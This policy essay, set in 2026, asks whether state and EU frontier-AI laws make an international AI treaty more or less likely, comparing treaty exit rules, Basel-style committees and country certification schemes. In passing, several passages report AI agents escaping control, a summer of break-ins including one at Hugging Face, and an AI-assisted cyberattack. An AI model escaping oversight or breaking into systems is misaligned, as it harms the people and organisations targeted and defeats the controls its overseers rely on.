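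New York's amendments brought the RAISE Act closer to SB 53, mostly by weakening it. But the state kept its 72-hour deadline and, unlike California, set up an office to supervise developers.

OpenAI has also changed its position. In March 2025 it asked the White House for federal preemption of state AI laws. It now favours "reverse federalism", in which states adopt matching laws one by one until they form a national standard that Congress can adopt. After the summer's break-ins it also asked California to widen SB 53. Matching laws give a company most of what preemption would, because it has one set of rules to follow. They also discourage any state from moving far ahead of the others, though Illinois went ahead anyway. OpenAI's support for matching laws is therefore not the same as support for stricter ones.

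Treaties are usually slower to improve than national laws. Amendments normally need the consent of the parties and then ratification by each, and a state that doesn't ratify stays bound by the old text. Under the Montreal Protocol on ozone, however, the parties can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers by a two-thirds vote that binds everyone. An AI treaty without a similar rule might have kept the compute thresholds of 2023 in place for a decade.

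### States leave treaties too

Treaties are not permanent either. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia and decided they might need landmines to defend themselves. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on February 5, 2026 without a successor. It allowed only one extension, which the two countries used in 2021.

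In the United States, it can be easier for a president to leave a treaty than to override a state law. Presidents have withdrawn the country from treaties without asking Congress, and no court has stopped them. President Trump left the Paris climate agreement this way, with a letter to the UN in January 2025 that took effect a year later. He has also spent a year trying to get rid of the state AI laws, but hasn't succeeded because that requires Congress or a court.

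The table compares how each kind of rule ends.

| Rule | Who can end it | Notice owed to other countries | Can another country object in law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's legislature and governor, or Congress | None | No |
| The AI Act's frontier rules | The European Parliament and the member states, on a proposal from the Commission | None outside the EU | Not if the EU amends them lawfully |
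| Council of Europe AI convention, once in force | Any party, for itself | At least three months | Yes, until the exit takes effect |
| Mine Ban Treaty | Any party, for itself, unless it is at war | Six months | Yes, until the exit takes effect |
| New START, until 2026 | Either party, for itself, or expiry | Three months for withdrawal, none for expiry | Yes, while it lasted |

A repeal in California would normally take effect on the following January 1, which would give other countries some warning. But the delay is only a side effect of the state's legislative calendar, and the legislature could shorten it with a two-thirds vote. By contrast, the five countries that left the Mine Ban Treaty, which still has more than 150 parties, had to formally notify every other party and keep observing the ban for another six months.

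Breaking a treaty's exit rules also has consequences, though modest ones. The Mine Ban Treaty doesn't let Ukraine leave while it is at war, so in 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. The text doesn't provide for suspension, and several parties formally objected. Russia suspended New START in 2023, which that treaty didn't allow for either. The United States called this legally invalid and stopped sharing data in response, though both countries said they would keep to the limit on deployed warheads. In both cases the other parties knew that a rule had been broken and had a recognised right to respond, but their objections didn't remove Ukraine's mines or bring American inspectors back to Russia.

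Matching national laws provide none of this, so the US would not have owed the EU any notice if Congress had passed the moratorium. For frontier AI, the length of the notice would matter a lot. If Chinese developers are about six months behind American ones, as Scher and colleagues estimate, a state that left a treaty after three months' notice could resume frontier development before its rivals had rebuilt their programmes. It could also prepare in secret and give notice once it was ready, unless inspectors were there to see the preparations.

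## Do domestic laws make an international agreement less likely?

A national law that does less than a treaty is still worth having, unless passing it reduces the chance of getting the treaty. The worry that it does goes roughly like this:

1. A government passes a law that makes AI developers disclose how they manage severe risks.
2. When campaigners ask for a prohibition, at home or by treaty, ministers reply that a law already deals with the problem.
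3. Voters and journalists accept the reply, and the pressure for a prohibition falls.
4. Disclosure becomes the most that anyone expects of a developer, including governments that negotiate with one another.

A minister who cites existing law may sincerely believe that it is enough, or may know that a disclosure law prohibits nothing and cite it because a ban would annoy companies or because treaties are a lot of work. The words would be the same in either case, so a single statement rarely shows whether the minister is sincere.

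Bad news about a domestic law is a better way to tell politicians who are sincerely mistaken about it from those using it as an excuse. In August a California official testified that the Hugging Face break-in fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. That gave politicians who had sincerely thought the law covered escaped agents a reason to reconsider, while those who wanted an excuse could go on citing it. Until such news comes out, a sincere mistake harms the chances of a treaty as much as a cynical excuse does.

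### What governments have said

In September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. The European Commission, the United States and the United Kingdom do not appear to have answered it formally. Their known positions come from speeches, debates and press briefings.

Within two days of the launch, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a UN debate that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025). The Stimson Center, a think tank, noted that many countries at the Security Council debate supported meaningful human control of AI but disagreed about whether the Council should have a role.

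Kratsios repeated the refusal at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, adding that AI governance "must be local". In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he argued that global governance means bureaucracy and a loss of national self-determination, and that a focus on "speculative risks" holds back competition. These reasons don't rely on domestic law. The national framework he wanted Congress to write would protect children, intellectual property and workers, and prevent censorship. He didn't mention catastrophic risk. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* also connects the administration's stance to its doubts about large-scale risks, which Kratsios had called an "ideological fixation". The administration is trying to overturn SB 53, so it has no reason to cite that law as grounds for refusing an international agreement.

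The European Commission came closer to giving the reply that campaigners fear. In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV called in an encyclical for the world's governments to impose stricter limits on AI. *The EU responds to the Pope's call on AI* (Dell'Omodarme, 2026) reports that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied that in Europe "an effective legal framework on AI is already a reality", and listed the AI Act and three other EU laws. But Regnier also said that the Commission fully shared the Pope's position, and he didn't reject an international ban. Four months later the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, joined the leaders and ministers of 21 countries in asking for more international control.

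In another European case, four members of the European Parliament put a written question to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, while the EU was debating a ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes. She pointed to existing laws, starting with the Digital Services Act, according to Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes*. The Parliament and the member states still agreed on a ban, in the same May 2026 deal that postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. "Today the EU has drawn a red line," said Michael McNamara, a member of the Parliament (Brussels Signal, 2026). So citing existing law doesn't always relieve the pressure for new rules. It may relieve more of that pressure when the harm is an escaped AI agent, because the victims of deepfakes are easier to recognise.

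### Britain cites laws it already had

The best evidence for the worry that domestic laws make an international agreement less likely comes from the House of Lords. On January 29, 2026, Lord Hunt asked what plans the British government had to propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. Baroness Lloyd, the minister, replied that existing regulators oversee most AI systems where people use them (Hansard, 2026). She praised the AI Security Institute for testing more than 30 models and called close collaboration with AI labs "the best way to proceed". She endorsed international cooperation in general but didn't mention the moratorium. Hersey (2026), in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, read the reply as a dismissal.

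Three weeks earlier another minister, Lord Leong, had told peers that "existing frameworks already matter", citing data protection and equality law (Hansard, 2026). Neither would stop a company from building a superintelligent system. Lord Clement-Jones, who signed the Global Call, asked whether this approach gave developers of general AI "a free pass". Leong answered that the government was still working out where in the industry to regulate. That sounds more like indecision than an attempt to use existing laws as an excuse not to act.

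Britain has no frontier AI law, but its ministers could still answer calls for a treaty by pointing to existing rules, because every government has some law that touches on AI. Converging frontier laws may make that answer more convincing, but governments can give it without them. Ministers can also use the campaigners' vocabulary without any law. According to Westminster Brief, one told the Lords that the Institute tests models "against clear red lines", including self-replication and deception, although the Institute can't stop a company from releasing a model that crosses them.

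Peers who doubted the moratorium gave other reasons. Baroness Neville-Jones thought the United States would obstruct it while Donald Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko thought it could not be enforced, and Lord Markham feared that North Korea or al-Qaeda would carry on regardless.

No official in these exchanges cited a frontier AI law as the reason the world doesn't need an international prohibition. Regnier and Leong came closest to doing so.

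### Agreements that fit the laws governments already have

Domestic law may shape the content of international agreements more than it prevents them. In September 2026 all the members of the G20, a group of major economies, endorsed principles proposed by the United States. The principles favour existing regulators over new AI watchdogs, and rules on demonstrated harms over rules on hypothetical ones, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). A government can endorse such principles without changing its laws.

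The Council of Europe's AI convention, a binding treaty, shows the same tendency. The European Parliament approved it by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, to embed the EU's existing AI legislation in a global framework (Digital Watch's *EU approves signature of global AI framework*). Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a British minister reassuring the Lords that the convention is flexible and leaves room for sector-by-sector regulation. The EU and Britain regulate AI very differently, yet each could present the treaty as describing what it already did. If the next agreement on frontier models follows this pattern, it will contain safety frameworks and incident reports but no prohibitions.

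The G20 text didn't stop four of its signatories, Germany, Canada, Australia and the European Commission, from joining the call for stronger control less than three weeks later. They wanted mandatory testing before release, outside experts with enough access to judge the risks, and shared reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI crossed agreed thresholds (Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The United States, China, Britain, Japan and India did not sign the call.

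### Where the deadline stands

With less than four weeks of 2026 left, governments have not agreed on red lines and will almost certainly miss the deadline. The FAQ of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* also sets an easier target. By the end of the year, either someone would initiate a UN General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states would launch negotiations in a joint ministerial statement. The September statement looks a little like the second option, but its signatories only asked others to consider a new body. They didn't open treaty talks or name anything a treaty should prohibit.

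The campaign had also hoped that states would endorse some initial red lines at the India summit. Its own account of progress mentions a workshop in Delhi during the summit but no endorsement. The campaign counts Vice President JD Vance among the leaders who support binding international guardrails, which is hard to reconcile with what Kratsios said in Delhi.

Others are now working to later dates. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a G20 deal in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). His core principle is that humans must always retain control over AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). In November, the UN Secretary-General asked for safeguards within a year, a period that also extends beyond the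 Call's deadline.

Britain's position has changed a good deal since January. Burnham has since replaced Keir Starmer, and on November 30 he told a parliamentary committee there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry the week before. Either the change of leader or the attack could explain the shift.

As well as using a domestic law to put off a treaty, a government can use treaty talks to put off a domestic law. Britain will seek an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), although members of Parliament want stronger oversight at home. In the January debate, a peer complained that the government had promised binding regulation in July 2024 and had since produced neither a consultation nor a draft. *'Rise to this moment'*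 (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump rejects the global rules Burnham wants from the G20. If the talks fail, Britain could end up with neither a treaty nor a domestic law.

### How domestic laws could help

Existing laws can also make a treaty easier to write, because negotiators could borrow wording that companies and regulators have tried out. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* criticises national efforts as fragmented and often voluntary, but treats them as a foundation for an international agreement. The campaign reports that the same six subjects came up separately at each of its workshops: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattack, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. The EU's Code of Practice already covers four of these for frontier models, and the American state laws cover three.

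Treaty drafters could also learn from the failures of domestic laws. SB 53's definition of an incident mostly requires that someone be hurt, so it missed hundreds of escaped agents this summer. Without that example, the drafters might have made the same mistake in a treaty, which is much harder to amend.

The argument that laws give governments expertise is weaker. The EU's AI Office is learning to question developers because the AI Act requires it to. But Britain's AI Security Institute has tested more models than most regulators without any statute. It got its expertise from money, staff and the companies' consent. A legal power to make companies open their models to the Institute might help, and Lord Tarassenko suggested that the government consult on its pros and cons.

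A domestic law can give companies a reason to want a treaty. In 1977 the United States made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials. Exporters complained that they were losing contracts to foreign rivals who could still pay bribes, and in 1988 Congress told the president to seek an international agreement. The members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, signed a convention against foreign bribery in 1997, twenty years after the American law.

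Some AI companies and their staff also support international coordination. In June 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki called for an international body that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed", according to Gizmodo. Anthropic had made a similar statement the week before. In July staff from rival AI companies asked Washington to support an international effort to build tools for pacing development. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that this agreement among rivals' staff was "striking". Z.ai, one of China's leading developers, signed the Global Call as an organisation. Pachocki and Anthropic's chief information security officer signed as individuals.

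The frontier laws probably have little to do with this. American companies lost business because of the bribery law, so they badly wanted their rivals to face the same rule. SB 53 requires some paperwork from OpenAI and carries a penalty of at most $1 million per violation, and the AI Act already applies to OpenAI's foreign rivals when they sell in Europe. Neither law puts a company at enough of a disadvantage to make it lobby for a treaty. The reason the companies give is that AI may soon improve itself faster than anyone can make it safe. A law that limited what American developers could build would make them much more eager for China's developers to face the same limit. The mild laws that companies accept most easily therefore do the least to make them support a treaty.

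Legislators offer more support for the hopeful view that domestic laws need not make an international agreement less likely. Besides Scott Wiener and Brando Benifei, the Call's signatories include Sergey Lagodinsky, who negotiated on the AI Act for the Greens in the European Parliament. Armangau (2025) reports in *European lawmakers join Nobel laureates and tech leaders* that the signatories welcomed the EU's legislation but warned that a patchwork of national and European rules would not be enough.

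In September 2026 five sponsors of the frontier laws in New York, Illinois and California asked the leading labs to negotiate a common framework for pacing AI development that outsiders could verify. Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, said that this was not "a replacement for robust actions at the state, federal, and/or international levels". The sponsors don't regard their own laws as enough, which makes it harder for anyone else to argue that those laws make a treaty unnecessary. But people who write AI safety laws were always likely to want more of them, so the statement isn't evidence of what the average legislator or voter thinks.

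### What experiments on weaker measures found

Researchers have tested whether weak environmental measures reduce demand for strong ones. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz ran experiments to see how voters, activists and government officials would respond when companies adopted voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

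David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein (2019) found something similar in *Nudging out support for a carbon tax*, which reports six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking. Participants supported a carbon tax less when they could also choose a cheap alternative, enrolling households in green energy by default. The researchers attributed this to false hope that the problem could be solved without much cost. The effect disappeared when they told participants how little the cheap measure would achieve and made the tax seem less expensive.

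Neither study was about a treaty. Participants gave their views on policies within one country soon after reading about them, and none of them faced lobbyists or a rival state. The results are therefore weak evidence of how Beijing or Washington will behave in negotiations. They are better evidence about the public and officials, whose demands a treaty campaign depends on, and the conditions studied worryingly resemble those in frontier AI. Nearly all the leading Western developers have published safety frameworks, which is much like a whole industry joining a voluntary programme, and state laws have given this official backing. If the carbon tax result carries over, supporters of SB 53 can limit the damage to support for a treaty by saying plainly what the law doesn't do.

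### Nobody can rerun 2025 without the laws

Governments with frontier laws don't seem less interested in an agreement than those without them. The EU has the strictest law and asked for international control in September. Canada, Australia and Singapore have no comparable law and asked for the same thing. Japan and India also have none and did not join the request, and the US federal government, which has none either, is the most hostile to an agreement. These are only a few cases, and the comparison is confounded because a government that likes regulation will tend to want both a law and a treaty. It is also impossible to check whether the EU would have pushed harder without the AI Act.

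The fact that no official has openly cited a frontier law against a treaty is also only modest evidence that these laws don't weaken demand for one. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that they do or don't. Suppose also that the chance of a minister having openly cited such a law by now is 60% if the laws weaken demand and 20% if they don't, since ministers cite existing laws against almost any proposal. Hearing no such statement then lowers the probability that the laws weaken demand from 50% to 33% (0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.8)). But if ministers usually keep quiet about their reasons, and the 60% is really 30%, the probability falls only to about 47%.

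Other explanations for the missing agreement are much better supported. The United States rejects global governance on principle. Britain's change of position this autumn fits Chatham House's suggestion that rapid progress may need a crisis. The United States and China are also growing further apart, as the title of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests. In July, 29 countries, not including the United States, signed an agreement in Shanghai to found an AI cooperation organisation based in China (Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026)).

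SB 53 and the AI Act can't make a treaty that includes the United States much less likely while the US government is refusing to negotiate one for other reasons. They would matter more under an administration that was willing to negotiate. Opponents of a treaty could then argue that California, New York, Illinois and the EU already had frontier AI under control, and many listeners wouldn't know that those laws let each developer choose its own limit on risk.

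## Can governments coordinate their laws without a treaty?

Governments coordinate a good deal of regulation without treaties. Bank supervisors agree on how much capital banks must hold, and finance ministries press one another to police money laundering. Both work through bodies that have no legal authority over any country. Similar arrangements for frontier AI could do some of a treaty's six jobs. The table lists five such arrangements, starting with the loosest, and shows what each could achieve if governments set it up well.

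| Arrangement | Common content | Obligations between states | Reach over outsiders | Assurance that others comply | Durability | Limits on governments themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint declaration | In outline | Political only | No | No | No | Possible, but unchecked |
| Shared technical standards | Yes, on methods | No | If buyers ask for them | About companies only | Partly | No |
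| Information-sharing between regulators | No | Political only | No | Partly | No | No |
| Committee of regulators | Yes | Political only | If outsiders copy its rules | Yes | Partly | No |
| Certification of countries | Yes | Political only | Yes, through trade | Yes | Partly | No |

None of these creates a legal duty between states, because an agreement that did would be a treaty whatever its title. A government that breaks such an agreement loses only some reputation and perhaps some trade, which is one reason governments sign these agreements more readily than treaties. The committee and the certification scheme would do the most to coordinate national laws, and both have working precedents outside AI.

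### How bank supervisors do it

The German bank Herstatt collapsed in 1974 and left banks in other countries unpaid. The central bank governors of the leading industrial economies responded by founding the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which now writes the main international standards for banks. Its members are central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, including the United States, the EU, China and Russia.

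According to the Basel Committee's *Charter*, the committee's decisions "do not have legal force". Members agree on standards by consensus, and each commits to writing them into its own law by a date the committee sets. The standards are minimums, so a country may adopt stricter rules. Members also commit to letting the others assess their rules.

In December 2014 the Basel Committee published its *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union* and its *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the United States*, the sources for the figures below. The EU and the United States together held most of the world's banking assets. The committee graded each part of their capital rules on a four-point scale and then gave each jurisdiction an overall grade.

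| Grade | Parts of the EU's rules | Parts of the US rules |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 8 | 7 |
| Largely compliant | 4 | 4 |
| Materially non-compliant | 1 | 2 |
| Non-compliant | 1 | 0 |
| Overall | Materially non-compliant | Largely compliant |

The EU received one of its poor marks mainly for how it treated loans to governments and companies, including small and medium-sized ones. Basel's basic rule requires a bank to hold capital worth at least 8% of its risk-weighted loans, or €80 million against €1 billion of loans at full weight. EU law multiplied the requirement by 0.7619 for many loans to small businesses, cutting the €80 million to about €61 million.

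American regulators found the Basel Committee's review of their rules "substantively both fair and accurate", if somewhat negative in tone, according to American Banker's *US makes progress on Basel III while Europe lags*. Members of the European Parliament responded much more harshly to the review of the EU's rules. They said the EU's changes were meant to help banks finance the economy, and one dismissed the committee as "working without legitimacy", the Lincoln Daily News reported. In 2019 the EU extended its capital discount for small-business lending to larger loans.

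Bruegel's *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III* pointed out that every other jurisdiction the committee had reviewed by then, including China and Japan, had earned the top grade. Many had changed their rules to get it. So published assessments do influence governments, but they had the least effect on the two most powerful members, the United States and the EU. The next package of standards was due in national law by January 2023, but American regulators didn't publish a proposal until that July, and the EU began applying most of the package only in 2025.

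A committee like this could have helped with frontier AI. If regulators had agreed that developers must report escaped agents even when nobody is hurt, reviewers would have found the gap in California's SB 53 before the summer's break-ins exposed it. New York and Illinois would then have had a reason not to copy the gap.

The Basel assessments compare legal texts and do not cover how supervisors apply them. An AI committee that copied the method could assess SB 53 without learning whether any developer obeys it. The Basel rules also rely on a number that supervisors can calculate, and nothing comparable exists for AI, where each developer chooses its own risk threshold.

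### Certifying countries instead of companies

Basel relies on embarrassment, which costs a powerful government very little. A certification scheme would add a cost in trade. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed one that would work like this:

1. The countries with leading AI companies set up domestic regulators and help other countries do the same.
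2. A group of them founds an International AI Organization, which works out minimum standards with those regulators.
3. Each country writes the standards into its own law. For example, a government might license the training of any model above 10^24 FLOP, the companies that train such models, and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips.
4. The organisation examines the country, not its companies. It certifies the country if the standards are in law and the regulator can reliably enforce them.
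5. Certified countries refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified ones. They can also refuse to sell them AI chips.
6. In a stronger version, a country must adopt those trade restrictions to be certified at all.

The last step makes enforcement easier. Punishing a country that breaks an agreement usually takes effort, so each government hopes another will do it. If the restrictions are already in every country's law, they apply automatically, and governments would have to act together to avoid them. Trager and colleagues acknowledge a drawback: if one large market leaves, a series of others could follow.

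They argue that no treaty is necessary, because each country would act under its own trade law. One of their three models, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), supports this. The G7 governments set it up in 1989 without a treaty, and it puts countries with weak controls on money laundering on a "grey" or "black" list. Turkey was put on the grey list in 2021 and came off it in June 2024, the same week its parliament passed a law regulating crypto-asset companies. The other two models, the UN's civil aviation and shipping agencies, are weaker precedents because both were set up by treaty.

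Like the penalties in the two-state example, the trade threat works only if exclusion costs a country enough. Suppose a country's AI companies make $6 billion a year in profit from exports, and its government thinks lax rules are worth $2 billion a year. If certified countries account for a third of that profit, exclusion costs the country $2 billion, as much as it gains by staying out. If they account for more than a third, it should join. But a government that valued its lead over a rival at $7 billion a year would stay out even if every foreign customer were in a certified country.

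*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* (Trager, Kreps and Harack) suggests starting with a few major players. They could pressure a middle-sized country effectively, but pressuring the United States would be much harder, because the EU would have to cut its own businesses off from most of the best models and keep them cut off. In June, Washington's export order cut them off from only two models, both Anthropic's, and only briefly.

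Enforcement is even harder for software. A customs officer can turn back an uncertified aircraft, but can't tell whether an engineer used a downloaded Chinese model to design a gearbox. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that export controls would have to evolve to control software.

The scheme leaves supervision of companies to national regulators, so that no foreign inspector learns OpenAI's or DeepSeek's secrets. This makes it easier for both governments to accept, but other countries would trust a certificate for China only as much as they trusted China's regulator. Secrecy could also make the standards harder to update. If one laboratory found a way to train models with a tenth of the computation, the 10^24 threshold would let through models that used to need 10^25. The government that knew about the discovery would be reluctant to explain why the threshold had to be lowered.

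The scheme excludes military and intelligence systems. Trager and colleagues expect slower progress there and think civilian rules could be a testing ground.

### Tying market access to red lines

The certification proposal doesn't specify what the standards should require. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, or substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. Scientists including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio agreed the statement in Beijing as part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Under the proposal, domestic regulators would adopt aligned rules to prevent this behavior, and a country's rules would have to pass an international audit for it to have access to global markets.

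None of the four converging regimes would pass such an audit today, so it would put pressure on the EU and California as well as China.

Six months later, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed a gentler start. It calls for an international body of national safety authorities that would first make sure each state registers its most advanced models and requires basic disclosures. The body could later make market access depend on compliance. The statement also asks states to recognise one another's safety frameworks, so that developers wouldn't have to prove the same thing twice. Chinese and Western scientists agreed on this, which is encouraging, but none of them could commit a government to it.

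### What both ideas lack

A committee and a certifier would each need a standard precise enough to grade countries against. They would also need a national regulator in every major country, and the United States doesn't have one for frontier AI. The bills now before Congress would create one, but for now an American delegation would have to explain the work of a few state offices that the federal government opposes.

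Reviewers would also need ways to check what they are told. The IDAIS statement of September 2024 calls for governments to fund research into methods that would let states verify one another's claims, including declarations of large training runs. Certificates pose a similar problem. International networks of accreditation bodies allow a certificate from one country to count in another, but *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) notes that these networks have not yet been extended to AI.

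Certification would also need countries with large markets to restrict trade, and none has offered to do so. A committee would be easier to set up, so governments could start with one and add trade measures if embarrassment alone did not make countries comply.

### What already exists for AI

Shared technical standards have spread furthest. The main one, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems, and auditors can certify a company against it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that India has adopted it as a national standard. But because the standard covers management, a certificate is not evidence that a model is safe. In the EU, a company that follows a standard is legally presumed to comply with the law only if the EU has formally adopted the standard for that purpose.

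Governments can draw on the same reference documents and still write different laws. Schwab and colleagues found that governments without a frontier developer used the same small set of international texts but diverged on nearly everything except subject matter. Of the seventeen jurisdictions in their sample that defined the models they regulate, fifteen described a model or the content it produces. Only the EU and South Korea added a numerical trigger.

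Government testing bodies cooperate more closely. In May 2024, at the Seoul summit, ten countries and the EU agreed that their AI safety institutes would work together, according to *Part 4*, a guide by the law firm RPC. The institutes launched a network that November, with the United States but not China among its founding members. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the word "safety" is no longer in its name. Its members have run the same tests on the same models to see whether their results agree.

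*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) describes such institutes as technocratic domestic bodies that could help to write standards. Helping with standards is probably the network's most useful role. If the EU's AI Office and Britain's institute used the same test of how much a model helps with biological weapons, regulators could compare the results and a later committee could grade them. But the network can't make a developer submit a model or a government act on a bad result.

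### The Paris Call and the UN Secretary-General's deadline

On November 9, 2026, governments and companies agreed to the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies. A list published the next day in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has nine of each. It adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but does not include Sakana AI, a Japanese company. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI appear on both lists.

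The absentees matter more than the signatories. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Neither list includes the European Commission or any American state, the authorities that enforce the frontier laws.

The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public repository of results in a standard format. Developers also promise mechanisms to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use, much as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required.

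Other promises are weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the parties will share information on serious incidents while "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The text sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk, and CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak. Developers also undertake to comply with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised, but this has little effect so far in Canada, which has no frontier AI law.

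Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados on November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also called for more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The next day he told the Security Council that cooperation should mean common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of evaluating and verifying risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

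In the same speech he repeated his call for negotiations on a "legally binding instrument" covering autonomous weapons. For frontier models he asked for a "framework", which could mean a treaty, a Basel-style committee or another declaration. He may have kept the term vague on purpose, because the United States rejects anything that resembles global control.

Guterres wants governments to build on two existing UN bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI provides all countries with the same evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance lets every country take part in discussions. Neither supervises developers, so the independent oversight would have to come from elsewhere.

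### What California and New York may sign

Since Washington refuses to coordinate with Europe, the US states with frontier AI laws might do so themselves, but the Constitution limits them in two ways. The Treaty Clause bars states from entering into any "Treaty, Alliance, or Confederation", even with Congress's consent. The Compact Clause requires Congress's consent for any "Agreement or Compact" with another state or a foreign power. The Supreme Court has read the Compact Clause narrowly since the nineteenth century, requiring consent only for agreements that increase the states' power at the expense of the federal government.

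California has tested these limits with its climate policy. The state caps greenhouse gas emissions and makes companies hold tradable permits. California and the Canadian province of Quebec agreed to accept each other's permits and auction them jointly. In October 2019 the first Trump administration sued, arguing that the agreement violated both clauses.

Judge William Shubb, of the federal court in Sacramento, ruled for California in March 2020. He held that the agreement was not the kind of alliance or transfer of sovereignty that the Treaty Clause forbids. He also held that it didn't need Congress's consent, because it created no joint regulator and left each government free to change its own rules or leave, as Ontario did within months of joining in 2018. In July he rejected the argument that the agreement interfered with the president's foreign policy. The Biden administration dropped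 the appeal in 2021, so no higher court has ruled on the case, and other courts don't have to follow his decision.

California's agreement survived because it contained so few binding commitments. By that reasoning, California or New York could probably agree with the EU on a shared definition of an incident, exchange reports, or plan joint tests of a model. An agreement would be on weaker legal ground the more it did what a treaty does. A promise never to repeal SB 53, or a joint regulator with power over developers, would be much more likely to need the consent of Congress.

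An international body might certify California's rules, but the state couldn't impose trade sanctions, such as a ban on imports from uncertified countries, because Congress controls foreign trade.

Courts could also strike down a state's pact with a foreign government for interfering with US foreign policy. In 2003 the Supreme Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose Holocaust-era policies, because it interfered with the president's agreements with European governments on compensating victims. President Trump has told the UN that he rejects international control of AI, and his lawyers would surely cite the 2003 ruling against a pact between California and the EU. Their argument would be weaker than the one that succeeded in 2003, because it would rest on a speech rather than an agreement with another country.

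None of the three states appears to have signed an agreement on frontier AI with the EU or any other foreign government. The closest equivalents are the declarations of cooperation on personal data that California's privacy agency has signed since 2024 with its French, South Korean and British counterparts. Under these declarations, the agencies' staff share research and good practice.

California would probably have to amend SB 53 before joining an agreement to share incident reports, because the law allows officials to pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies but doesn't mention foreign governments. The AI Act already allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed a confidentiality arrangement. Under such an arrangement with California, the Commission could have sent the state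 the report that OpenAI filed about the German wiki.
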